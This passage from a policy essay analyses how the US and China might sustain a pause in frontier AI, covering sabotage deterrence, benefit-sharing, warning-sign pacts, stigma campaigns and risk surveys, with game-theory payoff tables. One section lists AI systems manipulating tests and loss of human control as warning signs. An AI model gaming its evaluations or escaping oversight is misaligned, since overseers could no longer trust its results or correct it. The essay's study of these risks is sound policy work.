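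In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more, assuming the United States is the leader. Delaney reaches this figure by multiplying three personal judgements. The first is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. The third is a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. A six-month delay is far shorter than the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

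Delaney finds the strategic case for Chinese sabotage strong, but thinks China's leaders and institutions might find it hard to begin. They would also have reason to fear American retaliation, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. China might instead hope to catch up by stealing the American model's weights, which would be much less dangerous than bombing a data centre. Delaney thinks most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. The US government might also find it easier to stop if China agreed to stop too, so sabotage would be more likely to produce a pause if China combined it with an offer to pause.

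### Unclear limits and the danger of escalation

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a country knows when someone has fired a nuclear weapon at it. AI projects grow gradually, so the United States could add a little computing power at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique that Delaney worked on with Peter Wildeford, lists this among several objections to the plan.

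Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting one limit at projects in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Small attacks could also show a rival that it was close to the limit.

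But the methods least likely to start a war are often the worst for sending a message. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. A government that blamed a software bug for its failed training run would not learn that it had alarmed its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the general risk of sabotage would deter developers even if nobody could trace a particular attack. That risk might discourage investment in a project, but a government would still not know which activities it had to stop.

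*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. If the leader's AI became very good at defending computers, the leader might no longer fear cyberattacks, and its rival would then have to choose between using missiles and doing nothing.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), such a standoff would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what rivals had to watch and attack. It would risk escalation, though so would a race. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either. To make it safer, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They compare the agreement on fortification to the 1972 treaty in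 which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

With these additions, MAIM begins to resemble the draft treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to make governments accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. A treaty could also make sabotage less dangerous, because both sides would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. But if a violation continued, one nuclear power would still have to risk war with the other to stop it.

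### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to examine whether AI rivals could make a similar bargain. The leader would share some of its discoveries, and the laggard would agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

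In their model, paying the laggard not to race works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that received a single large payment could keep the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the bargain. Sharing knowledge can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

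The bargain also depends on how far apart the rivals are. When the rewards for winning and for smaller advances along the way are both high, a laggard that is too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. A laggard that is too close will refuse one, presumably because it has a good chance of winning.

Stafford and Trager point to the record of the nuclear treaty. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They think that civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, although they acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to the treaty's success. The record therefore does not show how much of the restraint resulted from the assistance.

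Under the proposed AI bargain, only the laggard stops competing. The leader continues, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Having fewer competitors might make development safer, but a mutual pause would require the leader to stop too. The United States would then have to forgo further progress and also give up part of its lead by sharing enough technology to compensate China for losing its chance to overtake.

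Sharing could also speed up the race. Some critics of the nuclear treaty think that civilian help has spread weapons technology, and the problem may be worse for AI. The methods for training a useful general model are largely the same as those for training a more dangerous one, so a country that received them would be better prepared to break the pause. The leader could instead offer finished AI services or computing power for permitted uses, which is closer to what Scher and colleagues suggest. But these would do less to help the laggard resume the race, and in Stafford and Trager's model the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could otherwise do so. The laggard would therefore have less reason to expect the leader to keep sharing.

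Washington may not want to offer much in any case. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises it to limit talks with Beijing to an exchange of technical practices. That would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks, although these are among the most valuable things the United States could trade for restraint.

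### Warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact in which the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or stop when those signs appeared. The pact would not require them to trust each other or agree on a speed limit for AI.

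The signs could include an unusual increase in computing power, or AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves, manipulating tests more skilfully or quickly gaining dangerous biological or cyber abilities. The brakes would apply before a system had the dangerous ability, since by then it might be too late. Washington and Beijing would need to agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants, even if they still differed over censorship, privacy or military AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a related method that uses intelligence techniques to spot early signs that people are losing control of AI. The institute's staff presented it in Shanghai and Beijing.

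Waiting for warning signs could reduce the penalty a pause needs. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the penalty must exceed 0.7. If the signs led both governments to put the chance at 30 percent, a penalty of just over 0.2 would be enough. Above 34 percent, neither would want to break a mutual pause even without a penalty. But the signs might also show that victory was close. If they raised the payoff from advancing alone by 0.5, the penalty at 30 percent would again have to exceed 0.7.

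The pact would still need enforcement. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that countries are better off keeping the agreement. Wagman's model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Independent experts would assess both countries and companies. Those that met the standards would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. Wagman thinks a coalition such as the G20 would have to support any understanding between Washington and Beijing.

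More than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's cryptocurrency rules, which Wagman helped to design, without decades of treaty ratification. But such pressure works best on countries that depend on access to the world's largest economies. The United States and China are themselves the two largest, so a coalition that shut out either one would do itself great harm. Escalating penalties also take time to work. Regulators can still penalize a bank years after it breaks the rules, but a country that expected to gain a decisive lead within months might accept the early penalties and hope to win before the heavier ones arrived.

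## The view that stigma could change what racing is worth

Sanctions and sabotage work only if some government is willing to accept the losses that come with using them. Some opponents of the AI race hope that shame could serve part of the same purpose. If enough people thought frontier training was disgraceful, a country or company that raced would lose standing, and perhaps also allies, staff, investors or votes. This loss is called a stigma cost. A stigma-driven regime is a written or unwritten rule that people enforce mainly through such losses, with little use of inspections, trade penalties or force.

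### How shame could reach a decision to race

Stigma would probably affect companies' recruitment first. Frontier developers compete for a limited number of skilled researchers, who can easily find other well-paid work. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A steady loss of researchers would slow a company, though a single resignation hardly does. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees who signed July's open letter appealed to the US government. This was a milder course than resigning, and government rules would also hold back their employers' rivals.

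Frontier training needs enormous amounts of outside money, and investors who expected boycotts, hostile laws or embarrassment would demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere.

Both effects are weaker in a state project, because a government can pay for its own data centres and appeal to researchers' patriotism. Stigma would have to influence the government itself, through voters who can remove its leaders or allies who can withhold chips and diplomatic support.

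Stigma could also take away the prestige of being first. Gan's payoffs don't include prestige. If prestige added 0.3 to the 3.2 a country gets by advancing alone, a penalty would have to exceed 1.0 instead of 0.7 to deter the country. If the world saw the achievement as reckless, that 0.3 would disappear.

### Miller's case for moral condemnation

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argues that moral condemnation could slow AI more than formal regulation would. In a 2023 essay he predicted a backlash within about 20 years, set off by lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence. He wrote that films and novels have already made people afraid of artificial minds, so a few vivid scandals could turn that fear into moral disgust.

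Miller's argument depends on disgust spreading from an activity people consider evil to those who pay for it or do business with it. A backlash against AI researchers would therefore extend to their investors, and then to the cloud companies, banks and law firms that serve them. Miller thinks the researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to high status and have other careers open to them. Scientists in fields such as behaviour genetics, by contrast, have learned to live with decades of hostility.

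The 2023 essay took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but Miller has since advocated one. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, a 2025 interview with Shapira, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent and called AGI development "frankly evil". He argues that even if most people understood the danger, elections and treaties would take too long, especially while AI companies were lobbying against them, whereas friends and relatives of AI developers could start condemning the work at once. He would extend the stigma to safety researchers at the leading companies, but would later lift it for anyone who left and spoke publicly about what they had seen.

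Miller also expects condemnation to make a legal ban easier to pass and enforce, because voters would already consider the banned activity shameful and people would be more willing to report violations.

Condemnation can start sooner than a treaty, but it may not have much effect any sooner. More than three years after Miller's essay, the leading companies are still training stronger models. One reader of the essay feared that AI would take people's jobs too soon after most of them realised it could. Workers could then no longer put pressure on anyone by withholding their labour.

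### What a stigma cost does in the running example

In Gan's table, stigma works like any other penalty. The outcomes below are illustrations computed from that table, and nobody has measured stigma on the table's scale.

| Stigma cost | Who feels it | Stable outcome | US payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 on every advance | Both countries | One advances, the other pauses | 2.7 or 0.6 | 0.6 or 2.7 |
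| 0.8 on every advance | Both countries | Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 on advancing alone | Both countries | Both pause, or both advance | 2.5 or 1.0 | 2.5 or 1.0 |
| 0.8 on every advance | United States only | US pauses, China advances | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 on advancing alone | United States only | Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A penalty of 0.5 on every advance produces a game of Chicken, in which one side still races, while a penalty of 0.8 makes pausing the best choice in every case.

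Stigma may well fall only on a country that races alone, because when both race, each can say that the other left it no choice. With a penalty of 0.8 for racing alone, the game is a stag hunt, and a country should pause only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will. With a penalty of 1.5, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

If only Americans feel the stigma, and it applies to every advance, the United States pauses alone and gets 0.6 while China gets 3.2. That is less than the 1.0 the United States would get in a mutual race. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent when one country races, down from 40 percent when both do. But China gains the strategic advantage, and any American government would know this before it gave in to the pressure.

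In the last row, Americans condemn their government only if it races while China pauses. This protects the United States from having to pause alone, but it does nothing to stop the race.

### When a norm spreads and when it fades

How shameful racing seems may depend on how many others have given it up. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, analyses choices that depend on what others do, starting with ice hockey players who would not wear helmets. It quotes a magazine's explanation that some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. The magazine expected helmets to spread only if injuries frightened the players or a rule made everyone wear one. A company that stops training while others continue is in a similar position, because it falls behind and may look foolish.

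Suppose there are many developers, and the stigma penalty for racing rises in proportion to the share of them that abstain. The gain from racing also rises with that share. In Gan's table, racing brings an extra 0.4 if the rival races and 0.7 if it pauses, so if *x* is the share that abstains, the gain can be written as 0.4 + 0.3*x*. If the penalty is *kx*, where *k* is the penalty when everyone else abstains, abstaining is the better choice once *x* exceeds 0.4/(*k* − 0.3).

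| Stigma cost when everyone else abstains | Share that must abstain before the norm spreads |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | The norm always fades |
| 1.0 | 57% |
| 1.4 | 36% |
| 2.0 | 24% |

If stigma can subtract at most 1.0 from the payoff of racing, a norm that 40 percent of developers follow will fade. Racing then brings an extra 0.52 before stigma, which subtracts only 0.40, so those who had abstained start racing again. If 70 percent follow the norm, the gain is 0.61 but stigma subtracts 0.70, so the others stop racing too. A campaign can therefore seem to achieve nothing for years and then succeed quickly, or win many supporters and still collapse.

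Real developers differ in how much they would gain from racing, and a small difference can decide whether a norm against it spreads. Suppose ten developers have gains of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and each developer who abstains adds 0.1 to the stigma cost for the rest. If an eleventh developer abstains on principle, the cost rises to 0.1 and the first of the ten stops. That raises the cost to 0.2, so the second stops, and eventually all ten do. But if the second developer's gain were 0.25 instead of 0.15, a cost of 0.2 would not be enough to stop it, and only the first of the ten would abstain.

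Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a similar process among states. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. These governments act mostly for domestic reasons. Once enough have joined, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" begins, in which, they argue, governments adopt the norm because of international pressure, even without demand at home. A government whose public was indifferent to AI risk might therefore still join a pause.

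A norm can spread quickly without great powers leading it. Petrova, who studied the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, argues that great powers' opposition can even help a norm take off. But the United States and China do nearly all frontier training. Even if a hundred other countries condemned it and the norm looked strong, hardly any training would stop unless the condemnation changed minds in Washington and Beijing.

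An accident could push a norm past its tipping point, much as injuries were expected to make hockey players wear helmets. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately planned for a public revolt after an AI disaster. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. The executives also want to brief members of Congress before any disaster, to influence the laws that would follow. A disaster could therefore lead to rules that the companies helped shape, which might fall well short of a pause.

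### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, tried to establish a norm against superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

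The organisers looked for support far outside the field of AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio beside Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope also signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows how celebrities helped attract attention. By November more than 50,000 people had signed, and the AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives a figure of about 68,000 for late 2025.

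The Statement condemns nobody, although one of the evangelical signatories, Johnnie Moore, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This mild reading makes the Statement easier to sign but gives people less reason to shun those who ignore it. The Statement also forbids superintelligence without specifying which training runs would break the rule, so a company can keep training stronger models and say that it has not yet reached superintelligence.

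To show that the public agreed, the Future of Life Institute published its recent survey of 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73 percent wanted strong regulation. Only 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the 64 percent figure.

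The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95 percent includes people who were undecided or would accept somewhat slower development. The survey also measures only opinions, which affect a company only when people act on them by quitting, selling shares or changing their vote.

Many people who oppose the technology expect it to arrive anyway. About half of the respondents thought that companies would develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, and in the full report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority expected superhuman AI to be built eventually. This is a problem for a norm that depends on tipping, because people have little reason to avoid an employer or an investment over something they believe nobody can prevent.

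### Who would do the condemning

Condemnation is less of a burden than sanctions, which disrupt the trade of the countries that impose them. In the earlier example, sanctions needed more than a 37 percent chance of bringing China back into the pause. If condemnation lowers the United States' payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.3, a 24 percent chance is enough. Even if condemnation didn't lower the payoff at all, the figure would fall only to 21 percent, because the United States must also keep pausing while China races.

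Other countries have no race of their own to give up, so they lose less by condemning a country that breaks the pause. But each may still leave it to the others, for fear of angering an important trading partner. Suppose that each of ten allies would lose 0.02 by criticising the country, and that each criticism would raise the chance of its rejoining the pause by one percentage point. If its rejoining is worth 1 to every ally, an ally gains only 0.01 by speaking, so it stays silent. Yet if all ten spoke, each would gain 0.10 and lose only 0.02.

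Outrage brings journalists readers and can bring politicians votes, so AI companies will probably always have critics. It is harder to direct the criticism at frontier training. One of Miller's critics expects the anger to concentrate on misuse of less advanced AI, while most of the danger lies elsewhere. A scandal over sexual chatbots might damage a company that makes them without affecting anyone's largest training run.

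### How strong the disgust would have to be

Several critics doubt that ordinary disapproval would slow a profitable industry. One argues that only a near-universal taboo, as strong as the one against incest, would be enough. Pornography, gambling and drugs remain huge businesses, although many people consider them shameful.

Miller replied that a few people with cheap equipment can make pornography, whereas advanced AI needs a lot of capital, skilled staff and cloud computing. Disapproving investors and suppliers therefore have more opportunities to stop it. This is a good answer for frontier training today. But stigma might push the work towards people who don't mind disapproval, and the critic suspects that a company the size of a large pornography website could build AGI. That becomes more plausible as better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs.

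The benefits of AI are another obstacle to stigma. One critic argues that people gave up technologies such as some uses of genetic engineering when the rewards were small or distant, but AI is already earning money. A society that felt less disgust toward AI would grow richer and could buy more computers, until its competitors had to drop their objections to keep up. Miller answers that the promised benefits of AGI are speculative, and that people who come to see a technology as evil also stop believing in its benefits.

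Research on moral attitudes gives Miller some support. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, found that most participants did not oppose AI use, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. In a later version of the study, people one standard deviation higher on a measure of moral opposition used AI 42 percent less, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). The moral views preceded the AI use, in some cases by more than a year.

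These findings concern people's own use of AI tools, so they don't show that anyone would punish a developer. They also suggest that stigma could make a pause hard to end. A pause is supposed to end once safety research has succeeded, and the Statement on Superintelligence lists conditions for lifting its prohibition. Opponents whose views don't depend on the consequences might want to keep the ban after those conditions were met. Governments that expected this might hesitate to encourage a stigma they could not later remove.

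Stigma, like any other penalty, must be larger to deter a country that might keep its project secret, because nobody can condemn work they don't know about. A country might also expect that other people's opinions won't matter once it has a decisive lead, so stigma has to take effect while the project is still under way. Stigma might make employees more willing to report secret work, but it could also persuade managers to hire only people they trust to keep quiet.

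### Whom the stigma would drive away

The researchers who care most about what others think of AI are probably also the most worried about its dangers. If they leave and less cautious people replace them, the race continues with fewer people inside the companies who would object to a reckless decision. Some of this may have happened already, since people who fear human extinction have a moral reason to avoid such work.

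In Gan's example, each country's payoff from a mutual race falls by 0.3 for every additional 10 percentage points of danger. Stigma could therefore do harm if it drove cautious people out of the companies without stopping the race. Miller would reply that concerned people have worked inside the companies for years, hoping to make them safer, and that AI capabilities have still grown faster than safety research.

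The campaign's tone could also matter. In an online forum discussion about calling AI developers evil, one commenter alluded to Nazi officials. An alignment researcher at OpenAI found the comparison abhorrent and said it made him less willing to talk to the people making it. He also thought that radicals often set back their own causes. Other participants supported stigmatizing the work of building superintelligence, but not calling everyone who does it evil or condemning people who develop self-driving cars. Miller agrees about self-driving cars, but he thinks polite persuasion has been tried for long enough.

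The campaign could also become partisan. Miller has appealed to American national conservatives in religious and patriotic terms, and one critic warned that liberals might start to support AI because conservatives attacked it. A norm that only one American party accepted would probably not survive a change of government. The Statement on Superintelligence avoided this problem by including prominent signatories from both sides.

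### Shame and reputation in China

A campaign of this kind needs journalists, protesters and voters who can criticise their own government, and they are far freer to do so in the United States than in China. Americans also seem more hostile to AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in an essay on China in the magazine Asterisk, found that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans.

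Asterisk warns that the Chinese figure may not reflect simple enthusiasm, because people may call AI beneficial when they feel they have no choice but to use it. Many Chinese people remember the 1990s, when the state dismissed tens of millions of workers and blamed those who failed to adapt for their own misfortune. Since then, people have treated each new technology as the "last bus", which they must catch or be left behind forever. In this account, the stigma falls on people who don't try to join the race, the reverse of what Miller wants.

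Surveys in China have found low support for a pause. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often go on to influential careers. About 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. Only 17 percent thought AI might threaten humanity's existence. In an American poll the year before, at least 58 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. An earlier Chinese survey found 27 percent in favour of pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

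About 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 percent doubted that anyone could develop it safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li caution that both answers match official policy, and that people in an authoritarian state may hide their real opinions. The survey also dates from April 2024, when AI was much less capable. Still, it suggests that the students might accept a pause if Beijing agreed to one, even though few would demand it.

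Stigma might therefore influence Beijing more easily through scientists and diplomacy than through the public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders about the dangers of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain under human control. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to existential risks.

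MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose the statements to show that China might cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample. None of the statements by Chinese leaders promises to stop frontier training. But the Chinese government has told the world it wants AI kept under control, so it would be embarrassed if others caught it breaking a pause. China also presents itself to developing countries as a responsible partner on AI, and a violation could damage that reputation.

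Beijing could use the same norm against Washington. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the scientist Zeng Yi tells a commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper that slowing down is better than risking an irreversible disaster, and that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. That standard would put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, since the United States has the most advanced AI. China Daily notes that the article's views are not necessarily its own, but it would hardly have published them if officials considered the subject forbidden.

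Stigma in the near future would therefore probably be stronger in the United States than in China, as in the row of the table where China advances alone. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute makes a related objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, noting that the Chinese company Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence and plans to invest more than $53 billion.

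Stigma in only one country could still help the two countries reach a bargain. In the earlier example, the United States pays China 0.8 to pause but could gain 1.5 by breaking the deal. A stigma cost above 1.5, felt only in the United States, would remove that incentive. With a cost of 1.6, the United States would get 1.6 by advancing alone and 1.7 by keeping the deal, so both countries would keep it. American voters would have to condemn racing strongly enough to restrain their own government, and also be willing to pay China to stop.

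## What Washington and Beijing believe they would win or lose

Penalties, payments and stigma can sustain a pause only if they outweigh what a government expects to gain by racing. That expectation depends on how much the winner would gain and how much harm a catastrophe would do to all sides. Researchers have tried to estimate both, but governments seldom publish such estimates, so outsiders have to infer what they believe from speeches, summits and export rules.

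### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey on the danger is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those invited. Respondents received differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

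| What the question asked about | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19% |

The median for the last figure is twice that for the first, though it should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate, and the mention of control may have brought a particular danger to mind. The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

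If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a mutual pause becomes stable when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 10 percent. Whether a typical researcher's estimate meets that threshold could depend on how the question is worded, since one wording gives 5 percent and another gives 10.

The survey also doesn't measure how much danger racing would add, which the models require and a government deciding whether to pause needs to know. A researcher who puts the total danger at 10 percent, and thinks a careful approach would still leave 6 percent, believes that racing adds only 4 percentage points. The answers are also three years old, and AI has become far more capable since. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years at 10 percent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI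 risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That period is much shorter than the survey's hundred years, but this is one person's estimate, and it made the news partly because it was alarming.

### Whether winning would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the assumption that the winner could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not make a reliable first strike possible or provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads.

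A disarming strike also has to work almost perfectly. If it destroyed 97 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal, 18 warheads would remain, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would let one country dominate the others completely. The recent record gives this doubt some support. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of the American frontier, and the winner's advantage is temporary if the loser can soon build something similar. The two authors think cooperation could bring most of the benefits people expect from a race, at much less risk.

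Supporters of the opposite view have two good replies. First, a lead of a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself quickly, because the gap in ability could widen faster than the other country could close it. Second, the winner might not need to disarm its rival, because it could come to dominate the world economy, or influence the rival's politics from within, without either country firing a missile. If Fearon is right, there is a limit to what the winner could do by force, but a government could still regard second place as a disaster.

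In the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, winning was worth 10 and losing 4. If a country that paused alone was sure to lose, racing raised its expected winnings by half the difference, or 3, which outweighed a shared harm of 2. If Fearon is right and losing is worth 8, racing adds only 1, so neither country would want to break a mutual pause, although each would still race if the other did. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because they disagree about whether winning brings a decisive advantage.

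Fearon thinks the greater threat is that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself. Even a government that considers rogue superintelligence a fantasy could fear such misuse. That would be a reason to restrain AI, though perhaps mainly a reason to keep it away from terrorists.

Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders thought that an American company was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack its data centres even if the weapons were in fact safe.

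### A lead of months in models and of years in chips

American officials describe a larger lead over China than measurements suggest. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot", but Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, and the US government's own testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Both estimates compare only released models, and either country could have more advanced systems that it has not released.

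The gap is probably wider in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent had an interest in presenting the export controls as a success, but the limit on Nvidia chips alone puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage. The best one China may buy under licence is the H200, which is in the company's second tier.

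The United States would not want to give up a seven-month lead, but China could hope to overcome one that small. If both countries stopped training and restarted together five years later, the old gap between their models might hardly matter, because the country with more and better chips would soon move ahead. Both governments could therefore care more about a pause's terms on chips than about who had the better model when it began.

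### Whose lead a pause would freeze

Gan's payoffs illustrate what is at stake and fit a simple pattern. A country that survives gets 5 if it alone gains strategic control, 3 if the two countries are level and 1 if its rival gains control, minus 0.8 if it advanced or 0.2 if it paused. Gan's countries start level. Suppose instead that the United States leads, with an 80 percent chance of gaining control if both race and the same chance after a pause that preserves its lead. A different pause might let China draw level.

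| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Both race, with a 40% chance of catastrophe | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Both pause and the American lead survives | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Both pause and China draws level | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The country advances alone | 3.2 | 3.2 |

(As in Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in a mutual pause and 20 percent if one country advances alone.)

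The United States would do best under a pause that preserved its lead, and would have no reason to break it. China would gain 1.8 by breaking that pause, but only 0.7 by breaking one that let it catch up. A penalty large enough to keep two evenly matched countries in an agreement would be much too small to keep China in one that kept it in second place.

Washington has the opposite worry, that a pause would let China catch up. If it expects that to happen, it will prefer a mutual race to a pause whenever it estimates the danger of that race at below about 21 percent. Most researchers in Grace's survey gave lower figures.

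Beijing would probably see the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as an attempt to freeze the American lead, because it forbids research on more efficient AI chips as well as on better models. Any agreement that let chip research continue would suit China better and alarm Washington. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 doesn't discuss a pause, but it claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposes attempts to hold other countries back through technological monopolies and exclusive groups. Beijing could easily use the same language against a treaty that fixed each country's relative position in AI.

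The United States already uses export controls to slow China's AI, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it would propose a pause only for the same purpose. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### The September summit

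China Central Television's *A US-China AI "Turning Point"?* (2026) traces the two governments' talks on AI from a meeting of their presidents in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks, and that November, in Lima, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to start a new dialogue. In July, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to The Beijing News' *Foreign Ministry* (2026).

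When Xi visited Washington in September, he said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". On September 25 the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said how serious an incident must be to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. China Central Television nevertheless called the channel an important breakthrough.

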